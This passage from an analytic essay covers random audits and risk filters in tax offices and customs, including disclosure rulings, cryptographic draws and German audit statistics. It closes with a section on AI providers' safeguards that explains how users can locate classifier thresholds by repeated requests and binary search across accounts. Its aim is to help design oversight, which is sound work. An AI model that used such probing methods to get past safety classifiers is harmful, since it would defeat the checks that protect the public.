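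He also argued that filters based on fixed rules need complete secrecy, while the general design of a self-learning filter could be public because it is complex and keeps changing. This is less convincing, because someone who submits many cases can game the filter by seeing which ones it escalates, without understanding the model. He also acknowledged that such a model can develop blind spots that are hard to find because nobody fully understands its criteria.

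To address blind spots, he recommended that 25 to 50 percent of the selection be random, which presumably means a share of the returns that officials review, not of all returns. If a filter flags 150 of 1,000 returns, a 2 percent random draw makes up only about 12 percent of the reviews, and the office would have to draw about 5 percent to reach his minimum. He gave no calculation for the 25 to 50 percent range. Since precision depends on the number of random reviews, a quarter seems more than a large tax administration needs to measure common errors, though a small office might need even more.

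#### Someone other than the public can check the filter

Courts regularly decide cases without making everything public, and Kroll and colleagues argue that good oversight doesn't require full disclosure. Tax filters provide some support for this, because the public learned about the inflated commuting claims and the thousands of false rental notes from audit offices, which had access that ordinary citizens lack.

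But audit offices check only from time to time, can't force the agencies they audit to act on their recommendations, and depend on what those agencies write down. GAO faced the last two problems with the IRS's sampling models.

Neumann therefore asked for a permanent auditor outside the tax administration. The auditor would have access to the software, the raw data and the results, but would have to keep the critical parameters secret. It would check the filter for bias and blind spots at least once a year, and any taxpayer could complain to it without going to court. Neumann also wanted officials to give written reasons when they ignored the filter's recommendation or ordered a review it had not recommended. The Code sets no interval for reviewing the filter and does not provide for such an auditor.

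### What courts and legislatures have decided

The American rule goes back to a dispute over random audits. In the 1970s, Susan and Philip Long used the Freedom of Information Act to request data from the IRS's Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, the forerunner of the National Research Program. The IRS resisted, partly because outsiders might use the data to reconstruct the DIF formula. In *Long v. IRS* (1979), a federal appeals court held that the IRS might have to disclose the data if taxpayers' identities were removed.

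Congress responded in 1981 by amending the tax code so that no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data it uses to set them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Those data include results from random audits, which an outsider would also need to find out how well the selection works. Researchers can still use such data when the government cooperates, as Henderson's group did, but they can't demand access once the Secretary has made that determination.

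European law starts from the person affected by a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The company that made the assessment said its method was a trade secret, and the information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

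The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not satisfy this right, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. Austria could not keep a rule that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal such a secret.

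This ruling concerns decisions that software makes alone, and a flag that merely sends a tax return to an official may not count as one. EU law also lets member states restrict the right by statute for purposes that include taxation. The explanation the court suggested would be awkward for a tax office with secret thresholds, because telling someone that a claim €50 lower would have passed effectively reveals the threshold. But the court's procedure, in which a judge or an authority sees the secret and the other party does not, would work for a tax filter too.

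In the United Kingdom, the dispute was about the first row of the table, whether a system exists at all. The First-tier Tribunal case *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) concerned a request to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. Elsbury, who runs a business specializing in tax relief for research and development, asked in December 2023 how the team that checks claims for this relief used large language models. HMRC twice confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it. In September 2024, it switched to neither confirming nor denying that it held any. The Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information, accepted this, reasoning that uncertainty deters people who plan fraud.

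The tribunal disagreed. HMRC had offered no evidence that answering yes or no would help anyone commit fraud, and because it had already given confirmation twice, the tribunal found its reversal "untenable". The tribunal also found that HMRC's silence had done harm. Claimants had received letters with American spellings and arguments that did not fit the facts, and some suspected that officials were feeding confidential research into AI tools without permission. Claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 a year to 66,000 in 2022–23. The tribunal thought it plausible that honest companies giving up had contributed as much to the fall as fraudsters giving up.

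The evidence for that last point was thin. It came largely from Elsbury, and nobody challenged it because the Commissioner did not attend the hearing. The drop in claims could also mean that HMRC's checks were working. The decision is more persuasive on the need for evidence. An authority that wants to hide even the existence of a system should be able to explain how someone would exploit knowing that it exists.

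The order was also narrower than some reports suggested. It required HMRC to say whether it held the requested information, and then either to supply it or to refuse with reasons. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) said that HMRC had to disclose whether it used AI to reject claims. A refusal can still succeed. In July 2026, *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (ICO, 2026), a decision on another request about research tax credits, allowed HMRC to withhold some information because releasing it could harm tax collection.

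### A random draw that insiders controlled

None of these rulings would show whether an office follows its own rule. This is especially hard to tell with random selection, because any single result could have come from an honest draw. If 2 percent of taxpayers are drawn for review each year, about 82 percent will avoid review for ten years, so an official's brother could do so without any favoritism.

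Examining many cases together can reveal things that a single case does not show. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) studied Toamasina, the main port of Madagascar, where about 16 inspectors each oversaw the collection of 1.3 percent of the country's taxes. Agents called brokers register shipments for importers. Software decided which inspector would review each shipment, but not whether it would be reviewed. It was supposed to give each new declaration to the active inspector with the fewest cases waiting. Faster inspectors would get more cases, but brokers would not be able to predict who would get theirs, so they would not know whom to bribe.

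The researchers compared each inspector's share of a broker's declarations with that inspector's share of all declarations. A typical broker registered 173 declarations in half a year, so if 16 inspectors worked equally fast, each would handle about 11 of them. Chance would very rarely give one inspector 40, so a number that high would suggest that someone had interfered with the random assignment. The researchers simulated assignment without interference thousands of times and counted a pairing of inspector and broker as suspicious only if it occurred far more often than chance could plausibly explain.

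Suspicious pairs handled about 10 percent of all declarations. The shipments they handled tended to have higher tax rates and suspiciously low declared prices, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. The researchers estimated that, without the scheme, the average declaration from a suspicious pair would have brought in 26 percent more tax and the port would have collected 3 percent more in total. Two inspectors typically accounted for more than half of the loss.

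The researchers inferred, without observing any bribes, that brokers were paying IT staff or the port manager to send them to a friendly inspector. The pattern remained after they accounted for work schedules and the inspectors' expertise in certain goods.

The port's ordinary statistics would have misled managers, because the corrupt inspectors looked like some of the best in the port when judged by revenue. The scheme steered the most valuable shipments to them, so declarations from suspicious pairs brought in $11,423 each on average, compared with $10,446 for all declarations.

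### How to prove a draw honest

A statistical test like this finds manipulation only after it has happened many times. Kroll and colleagues describe how an organization can make manipulation detectable from the start without revealing its criteria. Their method uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A program turns a file into a short code and produces a key at the same time. The organization can publish the code, and nobody can work out the file from it. When the organization later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that the file is the original, because no other file will fit the code.

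A tax office could use commitments for a 2 percent draw as follows. The numbers are unrealistically small.

1. **Commit to the rule.** Before the filing season, the office fixes its filter and its method for the draw. It also picks a secret number, say 1,377. It publishes commitments to the filter and the number, but not the filter or the number itself.
2. **Fix the list.** After the filing deadline, it publishes a commitment to the list of all returns, each with the taxpayer's permanent identification number.
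3. **Add outside randomness.** Only then does an independent body draw another number in public, say 4,821.
4. **Draw.** The software adds both numbers to each taxpayer's identification number and selects her return if the sum ends in 00 or 01. For taxpayer 8,302 the sum is 14,500, so an official will examine her return.
5. **Publish and verify.** Once the reviews are over, the office reveals 1,377 and the key. Taxpayer 8,302 can repeat the addition, and anyone can check that 1,377 fits the commitment from before the season.

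Real systems would use much longer numbers and a function that scrambles them, because plain addition would always select neighbors on the list together.

The order of the steps prevents cheating. If the office could choose its number after seeing 4,821, it could try different numbers until one spared a friend. If it used only the public number, taxpayers could work out immediately whether they faced a review, and some might use the time to invent receipts. Using both numbers stops the office from steering the result and taxpayers from predicting it. The delay before the last step also lets the office avoid telling people during a review that they were selected by chance, because doing so might weaken the deterrent effect.

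The public number also needs protection. Someone can weight dice or chill a lottery ball to recognize it by touch. An employee of an American lottery association went to prison for planting software on the computer that drew the winning numbers. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest combining numbers from several parties who don't trust one another, because the result is unpredictable as long as one of them chooses honestly. In 2016, the Chaos Computer Club had asked for a similar but simpler safeguard. An independent body would set the random number generator's starting number, or seed, at short notice. The office would have to use it and keep a record, so that repeating the draw would give the same result.

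None of this requires the office to reveal anything about its filter, because the draw doesn't depend on the filter. Checking the filter is harder, since taxpayers can't repeat a calculation they aren't allowed to see. One solution is to let a court or an auditor open the commitment and rerun the filter. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. The office commits to the filter, a return and the decision about that return. It then proves that the filter produces that decision from that return, without revealing any of the three. It can also prove some simple properties of the filter, for example that the decision would have been the same if the taxpayer's gender were different.

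Such a proof would assure taxpayers that the office had not singled them out. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the lottery for American immigration visas, which some applicants suspect the government of rigging. Winners can face reprisals from people who think a visa shows that they secretly work for the United States. If anyone could verify the lottery, winners could show that they had won by chance. An official who reviews a politician's tax return could use the same defense.

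But a commitment proves only that the office applied the rule it had fixed in advance. A filter that consistently ignored all online sellers would pass all these checks. Finding that kind of fault still requires random reviews.

### Cases that never enter the draw

The proof also depends on an accurate list of cases. In the visa lottery, an official could add invented applicants and give any places they won to friends. In a draw for review, the danger is that someone leaves a case out. The person whose case is missing benefits from the omission, so they won't complain.

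In Toamasina, after seeing the early results of the study, the head of customs suspended the head of the IT department and handed the draw to a private company, GasyNet, which assigned the inspectors with its own software from 18 November 2017. Suspicious pairings then fell almost to zero, which is the best evidence that the earlier ones were not innocent.

About four months later they came back. Chalendard and colleagues concluded that IT staff had found a way to temporarily switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of each new declaration. Declarations that brokers registered during that time never entered the draw. This affected 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, about 7 percent. Many probably belonged to honest importers who happened to register then, but more than a third went to suspicious pairs. Hardly any of the declarations that GasyNet did assign went to such pairs.

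The researchers roughly estimate that the port would have collected 2.6 percent more tax in this period without the manipulation, so the loss was nearly as large as before the reform. GasyNet ran the draw honestly throughout, but manipulation was still possible because customs staff controlled which declarations reached it.

GasyNet found the missing declarations by comparing the list of declarations it had assigned with the list of those that had cleared customs. Any that appeared only on the second list had bypassed the draw. This check required no knowledge of the risk criteria and no advanced cryptography. A daily comparison could have revealed the problem almost at once, but it came to light only about a year after the reform began. A tax office could run the same check by matching every assessment notice it issues against the list it committed to before the draw, provided someone outside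 the office receives both lists.

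## What counts as human review

A random draw decides whose tax return reaches an official, but what the office learns from the draw depends on how the official reviews the return. German audit offices have repeatedly checked returns that officials had already reviewed and found errors in a large share of them, even among those that the law required officials to examine comprehensively.

### Three kinds of review

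Suppose an employee's tax return includes claims for a €600 laptop, a home office and a 40-kilometre commute, and the filter flags the distance. An official could open the return, see nothing odd and release it. He could look up only the distance and correct it if necessary. Or he could go through every entry and ask for whatever he needs to judge it, such as the receipt for the laptop. Offices may record any of these as a review.

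| Kind of review | What the official looks at | Evidence beyond the return | Errors he can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The return as a whole, briefly | None | Those that catch the eye |
| Item check | The flagged entry | Whatever settles that entry | Those in the flagged entry |
| Full examination | Every entry | Whatever any entry requires | Those that the evidence can reveal |

A reviewer's detection rate therefore applies only to a particular kind of review and a particular kind of error. An official who checks only the distance has a detection rate of zero for errors involving the laptop, however careful he is.

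German tax officials are supposed to check individual items on flagged returns and examine randomly selected returns in full. The Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen Berlin's *Berichtsauftrag hinsichtlich Einzelplan 15* (2019) confirms this arrangement for Berlin. Officials are not supposed to approve returns without checking them, but the audits suggest that they often do.

The records can also omit work that officials have done. The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Arbeitsweise der Veranlagungsstellen für natürliche Personen* (2012) sampled 700 returns that had passed the risk filter without a note and that official statistics counted as automatic. Officials had already done substantive work on 90 percent of them. Mostly they were answering notes from another program that ran before the filter. In other cases they had corrected obvious errors early, which prevented a later note. Only 2 percent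 of all income tax returns for 2008 had passed both programs without a substantive note.

### What officials did with flagged claims

The Bundesrechnungshof used a fairly lenient standard when it studied the 2009 returns in seven tax offices. It checked whether the stated facts would justify the deduction and whether they were obviously contradictory, unclear or incomplete. If missing documents made a claim impossible to judge, it did not object. Apart from distances, which the auditors looked up with a route planner, its findings mostly concern things an attentive official could have noticed in the file.

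| Deduction | Claims flagged | Flagged claims handled wrongly | Doubtful amount per error | Passed claims with faulty entries | Doubtful amount per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 24% | 60% | €630 | 52% | €333 |
| Work equipment and miscellaneous | 15% | 68% | €605 | 60% | €155 |
| Second household near work | 79% | 39% | €1,530 | 100% | €591 |
| Meals while working away | 57% | 36% | €1,233 | 34% | €361 |

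Officials mishandled between 36 and 68 percent of the flagged claims, although they had to check only the item named in the note. They accepted expenses that taxpayers had claimed twice, and claims for more trips home than anyone could plausibly have made. They ignored signs that an employer had already reimbursed the cost. They almost never used a route planner to check commuting distances.

For three of the four deductions, the error rate was higher among claims that an official had reviewed than among those nobody had looked at. The filter had sent officials the larger and more suspicious claims, so the higher rate doesn't mean that they made the claims worse. Still, a flag offered much less protection than one might expect. Out of 100 commuting claims, the filter flagged 24, and officials mishandled about 14 of these, with roughly €9,100 in doubtful deductions. It passed the other 76,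 of which about 40 were faulty, with roughly €13,200 in doubtful deductions. So around two fifths of the doubtful money was in entries that the filter had sent to an official to check.

Some of the errors went against the taxpayer. One person sent in receipts for a second household but forgot to claim it on his return, which the filter could not detect. The offices also, on balance, allowed too little for the second-household claims that the filter passed.

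State auditors had found similar problems. In Hamburg, officials had dealt with only two thirds of the notes. Auditors in North Rhine-Westphalia found errors in more than a third of the employees' returns they examined, and those in Rhineland-Palatinate criticised the handling of notes in 75 percent of the cases involving a second household.

Officials were supposed to examine the randomly selected returns in full. These made up 2 percent of the returns the Bundesrechnungshof looked at. In 79 percent of the randomly selected returns, officials had left questionable entries unexplored, such as a computer claimed with no reduction for private use, or had accepted private legal insurance as a work expense. This figure probably rests on a small number of returns, and a questionable entry can turn out to be correct, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with a full examination.

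#### How one approval lasts for years

A careless review does more damage under the filter than it did before, because the software compares the next year's claim with the approved figure. Suppose the employee lives 25 kilometres from work but enters 40. The filter flags the increase, but the official lets it through. At 30 cents per kilometre and 220 working days, she deducts €990 too much. Next year she enters 40 again, and the filter detects no change. Unless the claim exceeds some other threshold or comes up for a periodic check, she can go on deducting the extra €990.

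Before the filters, an official had to deal with the return again the following year and could correct the mistake. The auditors therefore objected strongly to offices that told staff to skip or skim notes. One office had allowed its officials to leave certain notes unprocessed in the first half of 2010, until its superiors found out and stopped it. Two others had told staff for years to check most notes only roughly.

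#### The ministry's reply

The Federal Ministry of Finance denied that the offices were neglecting their duty to investigate. It thought they would be neglecting it only if the system failed to prevent wrong assessments even where errors were obvious. It also argued that random selection and periodic checks helped ensure that officials examined enough returns. The auditors answered that faulty entries were far too common for the ministry's argument to hold, and that the duty to check whether a return makes sense has no exception for small amounts.

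According to the auditors, the ministry replied about what the filter lets through but did not address the errors officials had made. Random selection adds little protection if officials leave questionable entries alone in four out of five selected returns.

### Full examinations that looked like item checks

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz looked at randomly selected returns in more detail eight years later, after the draw had become law. Its auditors examined 1,164 income tax assessments in four tax offices, including 488 from the random draw. They found defects in 293 of the 488, or 60 percent. The offices had set the tax about €184,000 too low in some of these and €9,000 too high in others, and had not properly checked amounts totalling almost €2.1 million.

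The auditors saw no difference in breadth or depth between these examinations and the ordinary handling of individual notes. A full examination should often involve asking for receipts, but officials made any inquiries in only one case in five. They skipped even simple checks of distances and working days when the entries looked doubtful.

The state's tax administration replied that officials had processed most of these returns before it trained them to treat randomly selected cases differently. It pointed out that officials were now changing more of the returns, which it took as a sign of improvement.

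In Bavaria, the tax administration's own inspectors objected to the handling of 34 percent of 349 random cases between 2018 and 2020, according to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022). The state auditors came across another 20 random cases while auditing deductions for supporting relatives, and objected to the handling of 16 of them (80 percent). Inspectors may be more lenient toward their own administration, but the 20 cases are too few to establish this, and they all involved one kind of deduction.

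An audit office counts a return as defective if it contains at least one fault, even if the official found several others, so these percentages are not detection rates. Suppose a return contains five errors and an official finds each with a probability of 80 percent. The chance that he misses at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A 60 percent defect rate could therefore occur whether officials find most errors or almost none.

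### Comparing officials with the filter

One audit seems to show that software checks tax returns much better than officials do. For the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Steuerprüfungen bei den Veranlagungsstellen der Finanzämter* (2018), auditors fully re-examined about 29,000 tax assessments from 57 offices. In income tax cases other than simple employees' returns, they counted errors separately in the parts that an official was responsible for and the parts that the software filter had cleared. They found errors in the officials' part of 43.4 percent of the assessments and in the filter's part of 11.1 percent.

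The auditors warned that their choice of cases probably explained most of this gap. They had deliberately picked important returns, with high incomes from several sources. The filter sends most matters in such returns to an official, and those it keeps are usually very simple.

The comparison can be misleading. Suppose officials get 45 percent of hard cases and 5 percent of easy ones wrong, while the filter would get 80 percent of the hard cases and 10 percent of the easy ones wrong. Officials are better at both. But if they receive all the hard cases and the filter keeps all the easy ones, the measured error rate will be 45 percent for officials and 10 percent for the filter.

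The earlier audit in the same state shows roughly how much the choice of cases matters. Its auditors took a representative sample of 5,000 returns for 2006 and objected to 11 percent of employees' returns and 17 percent of other returns. In the 2018 audit, which used hand-picked returns, the rates were 32 and 49 percent.

The 2018 audit gives more detail on the mistakes officials make. Of almost €140 million in errors, €135 million were in the officials' part. The costliest kind, at €39 million, arose when officials transferred figures from other authorities' notices, for instance about a taxpayer's share in a business. In one return, an official recorded such a profit €21 million too low, although the taxpayer had declared it correctly. The error would have cost almost €10 million in tax. Auditors had been asking since 2006 for software to transfer these figures, and this is a good task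 to automate whatever one thinks of the filter's judgement.

#### A detection rate in euros

The representative sample also gives an approximate detection rate. The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg compared the corrections officials had made with those its own auditors still found necessary. On an average employee's return for 2006, officials had added €71 in tax and the auditors found another €17, so officials had recovered 81 percent of the total. For the other income tax returns, the figure was 75 percent, up from 58 percent ten years earlier.

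These officials were working before the state introduced its filter. For 2008, the first year the filter ran on all these returns, the auditors objected to 15 percent of employees' returns and 19 percent of the others, slightly more than for 2006. The true rates were probably higher, because the hardest returns were still waiting when the auditors drew that sample. The filter was supposed to free up time for better reviews, but there was no sign of that in its first full year.

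The 81 percent figure is correct only if the auditors missed nothing. If they found only half of what was left, the officials' share drops to 71 of 105 euros, or 68 percent. This is a serious possibility. The error rate on employees' returns apparently rose from 8 percent in 1996 to 11 percent in 2006, but almost the entire increase came from commuting distances, which the auditors could check with a route planner only in the later audit. Taxpayers and officials may have been just as careless about distances in 1996, when the auditors had no way to detect it.

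### Why reviewers miss errors

Workload is the most obvious reason. In 2020 the Bavarian filter raised more than 8 million notes for about 4,700 officials, or around 1,700 each. They had roughly eight to check per working day, on top of everything else in the returns. The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Umgang der Steuerverwaltung mit digitalen Prüflisten* (2024) reports that three digital lists contained about 800,000 entries for officials to check in December 2022, an average of almost 13,000 for each of the 62 offices that assess income tax, and that officials were not following them up sufficiently. A quick approval clears a case from such a backlog just as well as a proper examination. One state told its officials in writing to avoid backlogs and to consider the current workload when deciding how closely to check a note.

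Vague instructions make this easier. Some of the seven offices in the federal study told staff to check random cases intensively, while others told them to check only whether the entries made sense. The national guidance on the statute later called for a "deeper" examination but did not define how deep. Bavaria let officials decide what inquiries to make, if any, and how extensive they should be, taking economy into account.

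Officials also differ widely when they judge risk themselves. In Bavaria they can put taxpayers in a low-risk class, which gets a more lenient filter. Among 507 units handling employees' returns, the share in this class ranged from zero to 62.5 percent. The auditors also looked up 88 people who had been investigated for tax fraud. Officials had reacted to the investigation in only seven cases, and five of the 88 were in the low-risk class. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) attributed similar problems to missing instructions and warned that they put equal treatment at risk.

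Trust in the software may be another reason. Officials spend most of their time answering notes, so they might naturally assume that an entry without a note is fine. That would explain why officials in Rhineland-Palatinate examined random cases no more deeply than others, though the auditors did not test this explanation. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested the general idea with a simulated flight task. People without an automated aid noticed 97 percent of certain events, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59 percent of the same events when the aid failed to point them out.

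#### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers got used to answering "no" and gave up searching sooner.

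Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that some of these misses were slips of the finger. In their experiment, the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Such slips can hardly explain the results of Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), who added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When some of them read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

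Reading a tax return is different from looking at a picture, but the same thing could well happen to an official who reads a hundred sound returns for every faulty one. Rarity probably doesn't explain the German findings, because faults were so common in those random cases that an official who looked properly would have found them all the time. Workload and instructions are more likely causes. Rarity should matter more in a system that already gets 99 percent of its decisions right, where even a rested and well-instructed reviewer will tend to stop looking for faults.

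### Written standards and second signatures

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz wanted the rules for random cases to state clearly that officials must:

- examine the return in full
- ignore any minimum amounts
- demand more than that an entry is "credible and plausible"
- request the necessary documents and receipts
- record what they did and why, including their legal assessment

The third point rules out approving whatever sounds plausible. Most false entries that succeed are plausible, so an official who works this way will mainly find clumsy mistakes. The last point lets someone else check later whether the official examined the decision or just approved it. The auditors had found few notes in the files, so they often had little to judge by besides the result.

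The auditors also proposed that the head of the unit sign off on randomly selected cases. The state tax administration said it would look at the rules again but rejected the signature requirement. The federal government and the states were developing a common scheme for second signatures, based on monetary limits and its own sample. The auditors replied that random cases deserved special treatment because the law allows the filter to run only if some cases are also drawn at random. A second signature is only worth having if the supervisor opens the file.

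#### Bavaria's dispute over quality teams

North Rhine-Westphalia went further, with some offices giving random cases to special quality units, where a second person checks the work. The national working group that evaluates the filter reported in 2019 that these units examined returns meticulously and produced valuable suggestions for adjusting the filter. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof recommended in 2022 that Bavaria consider similar teams. It wrote that attempts to improve matters by raising officials' awareness had so far failed.

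According to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the Bavarian finance ministry decided against the teams in November 2022, on the grounds that there was no evidence from across the states that they improved quality. The auditors pointed out that such evidence could hardly exist, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, and asked the ministry at least to propose an alternative. The state parliament's budget committee then demanded concrete measures by November 2024.

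The ministry reported that it had discussed random cases in detail at a conference of senior staff and in training courses to make the tax offices more aware of the issue. By June 2025 the auditors considered their concerns largely addressed.

It is difficult to see why, since raising awareness was the measure they had described as a failure three years earlier, and the published exchange contains no new error rate. The ministry was right that nobody had measured whether quality teams work, but it could have tested this cheaply in a few offices by sending half the random cases to a team, leaving the rest with ordinary officials, and having an outsider re-examine a sample of both.

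### How missed errors distort the estimate

An office that uses random reviews to measure errors sees only those its reviewers find. If they raise no false objections,

error rate found = true error rate × reviewer detection rate

If 1 percent of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 40 percent of the errors they review, the office sees an error rate of 0.4 percent. In the earlier example of a million decisions, perfect reviewers found 180 errors in 18,000 random reviews, which implied 9,000 in total. Reviewers who catch 40 percent of errors find 72, and the office concludes that there are 3,600.

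The usual margin of error does not show that the estimate is too low. It gives a range of about 2,800 to 4,400, far below the true total of 9,000. More reviews would only narrow the range around 3,600.

If the office knows the detection rate, it can correct its estimate by dividing by that rate, and 3,600 / 0.4 gives 9,000 again. The IRS makes a similar correction for undetected errors when it estimates the tax gap.

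Reviewers who object to sound cases cause the opposite error. With a as the share of sound cases they wrongly object to, d as the detection rate and r as the rate of objections, the true error rate is

(r − a) / (d − a)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Even a very small value of a matters when errors are rare. If officials wrongly object to one in 200 sound cases, they will raise about 89 false objections in the 18,000 reviews, more than the 72 real errors they find.

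A change in the detection rate can also look like a change in taxpayers' behaviour. If training raises the share of errors the office catches from 40 to 60 percent, it will find 50 percent more errors, although taxpayers are as honest as before. Rhineland-Palatinate's tax administration saw progress in the growing number of changed returns. It may have been right, but the number would also have grown if taxpayers had made more mistakes.

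Comparing the filter with the random sample is more reliable, provided that officials are equally good at reviewing flagged and random cases. In the example, 10,000 errors were in flagged cases and 9,000 in passed ones, so the filter missed 47 percent. If officials find 40 percent of each, they report 4,000 and an estimated 3,600, which still gives 47 percent. But flagged cases come with a note showing officials where to look. If they find 80 percent of the errors in flagged cases and 40 percent in random ones, the filter appears to miss only 3,600 of 11,600, or 31 percent. Finding a smaller share of the errors in random cases therefore makes the filter look better than it is.

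The German working groups that adjust the filter rely on such data. In Rhineland-Palatinate, almost 40 percent of the returns that the auditors examined also had data in the wrong fields or similar recording errors. The state's analyses mostly used the average extra tax from random cases, which doesn't show what was wrong with the returns or which rule would have caught it. The auditors wanted the state to study enough individual cases in detail instead.

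### Second readers and planted cases

One way to estimate an official's detection rate is to have a second official review the same cases without seeing the first's results. Suppose the first official finds 72 errors in the 18,000 cases, the second finds 90, and 36 are on both lists. The first official found 36 of the 90 errors the second found, which suggests a detection rate of 40 percent and a true total of 72 / 0.4, or 180. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones appear in the next catch.

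The second reader also finds errors that the first missed. Together they find 126 of the 180, or 70 percent. But the estimate assumes that the two miss errors independently. If both overlook errors that take a phone call to find, the errors they do find will overlap heavily and the estimated detection rate will be too high. Reading everything twice is expensive, and if the second person rereads only a tenth of the cases, she will find about nine errors, too few for a reliable estimate.

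When errors are scarce, the office can plant cases whose faults it already knows and count how many the reviewers find. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and afterwards tells the screener that the image was planted. The mammogram experiment used the same principle.

If officials find 20 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 40 percent, plus or minus 14 points. That margin alone would put the corrected total anywhere between about 6,700 and 13,600. With 500 planted cases, the range narrows to between 8,100 and 10,100. The 500 cases would add less than 3 percent to the 18,000 reviews and raise the share of faulty cases from 1 to almost 4 percent, which might keep reviewers more alert.

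Planting a convincing tax return takes some effort. The office could use an old return with a known error and change the personal details, but someone would have to reply if the official wrote to ask for receipts. The office would also have to remove the case before the computer issued a notice. Staff should know that such tests take place, though not which returns are tests. The planted errors must be about as hard to find as real ones, because obvious ones would make the detection rate look too high.

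An office can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. If auditors in Baden-Württemberg had planted an inflated commuting distance in 1996, they could not have expected anyone to find it, because neither they nor the officials had a quick way to check distances.

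## AI models and their users as the parties under review

A tax office can assume that the people it reviews file once a year, keep the same tax number for life and lose money if an official catches them cheating. If the office finds an error two years later, it can usually still collect the tax. A company that runs an AI system reviews two parties, the users who write the requests and the model that answers them, and few of these assumptions hold for either.

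| | Taxpayer | User of an AI system | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | One return a year | As many requests as the account allows | Every output, for all users |
| Identity | One tax number for life | An account that may be easy to replace | One set of parameters, shared by all copies |
| Sources of knowledge about the criteria | Officials' questions, advisers | Refusals, other users | Training, clues in the conversation |
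| What changes behavior | Back taxes, fines, conscience | Loss of access, prosecution, conscience | Further training, instructions |
| Remedy for a fault found late | Collect the tax | Close the account | Retrain or replace the model |

The statistics of random selection apply unchanged when the parties under review are AI models and their users, but these parties may not react to review as others do.

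### Users get an answer in seconds

AI providers run risk filters on requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that score an exchange and can block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, says the company chose a wide safety margin and so still blocks some harmless requests.

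A user whose request is blocked learns at once that the request, as worded, isn't allowed. Finding a single threshold takes about ten answers, which an employee would need ten years to collect but a user could collect in a few minutes. Requests can't be ordered on one scale as amounts in euros can, so finding the limits of a real filter takes more attempts. But a program can make them, and a user who finds a wording that works can post it for everyone else.

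Providers could make it harder for users to tell when a request has been flagged, but this would hurt honest users. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the software vendor Bike4Mind, when Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model answers it and the user learns of the switch. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5 percent of interactions. If the company switched models silently, probing the safeguards would be harder, but a biologist with a legitimate question would get a worse answer without knowing why.

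#### Why account-level review reveals less

A provider can also review everything an account has done and act later. Suppose a user sends 200 requests in two weeks and then loses her account. An instant refusal would have shown her which request was the problem, but now she knows only that one of the 200, or several together, caused the loss. If it was a single request, she could search for it by opening a new account, repeating half of the requests, and continuing to halve the suspicious part. The search takes eight rounds, since seven halvings can distinguish only 128 requests. At two weeks a round, she needs almost four months, and the provider may have changed its criteria by then.

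Someone with many accounts can test several groups of requests at the same time, so the delay works best where accounts are hard to replace, which is one advantage of making organizations apply for access. A person who can replace a closed account in five minutes risks almost nothing, so by the deterrence condition only near-certain detection would deter her. A hospital that went through a verification process has much more to lose, which puts it in a position closer to a taxpayer's.

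Account-level review can also find misuse that no single request shows. Anthropic described an example in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organizations. The individual tasks looked innocent, so a filter that scored them one at a time had little evidence of misuse. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out the operation's extent and closed accounts as it identified them.

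The same case shows the harm of acting late, since the hackers got into a small number of their targets. It also shows why providers keep records. According to Bike4Mind's summary, anyone who uses Fable 5 must accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. A reviewer who becomes suspicious today can therefore still read what the account did last week, just as an audit in Uruguay covers three years of past returns.

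Honest users can also look suspicious. A nurse whose question about overdoses is wrongly flagged will probably rephrase it and try again, and her second and third attempts look like probing to software. A human reviewer who reads the whole conversation can often tell the difference. Providers therefore have a reason to have a person review a suspicious series of requests before closing an account, as long as the possible harm isn't imminent.

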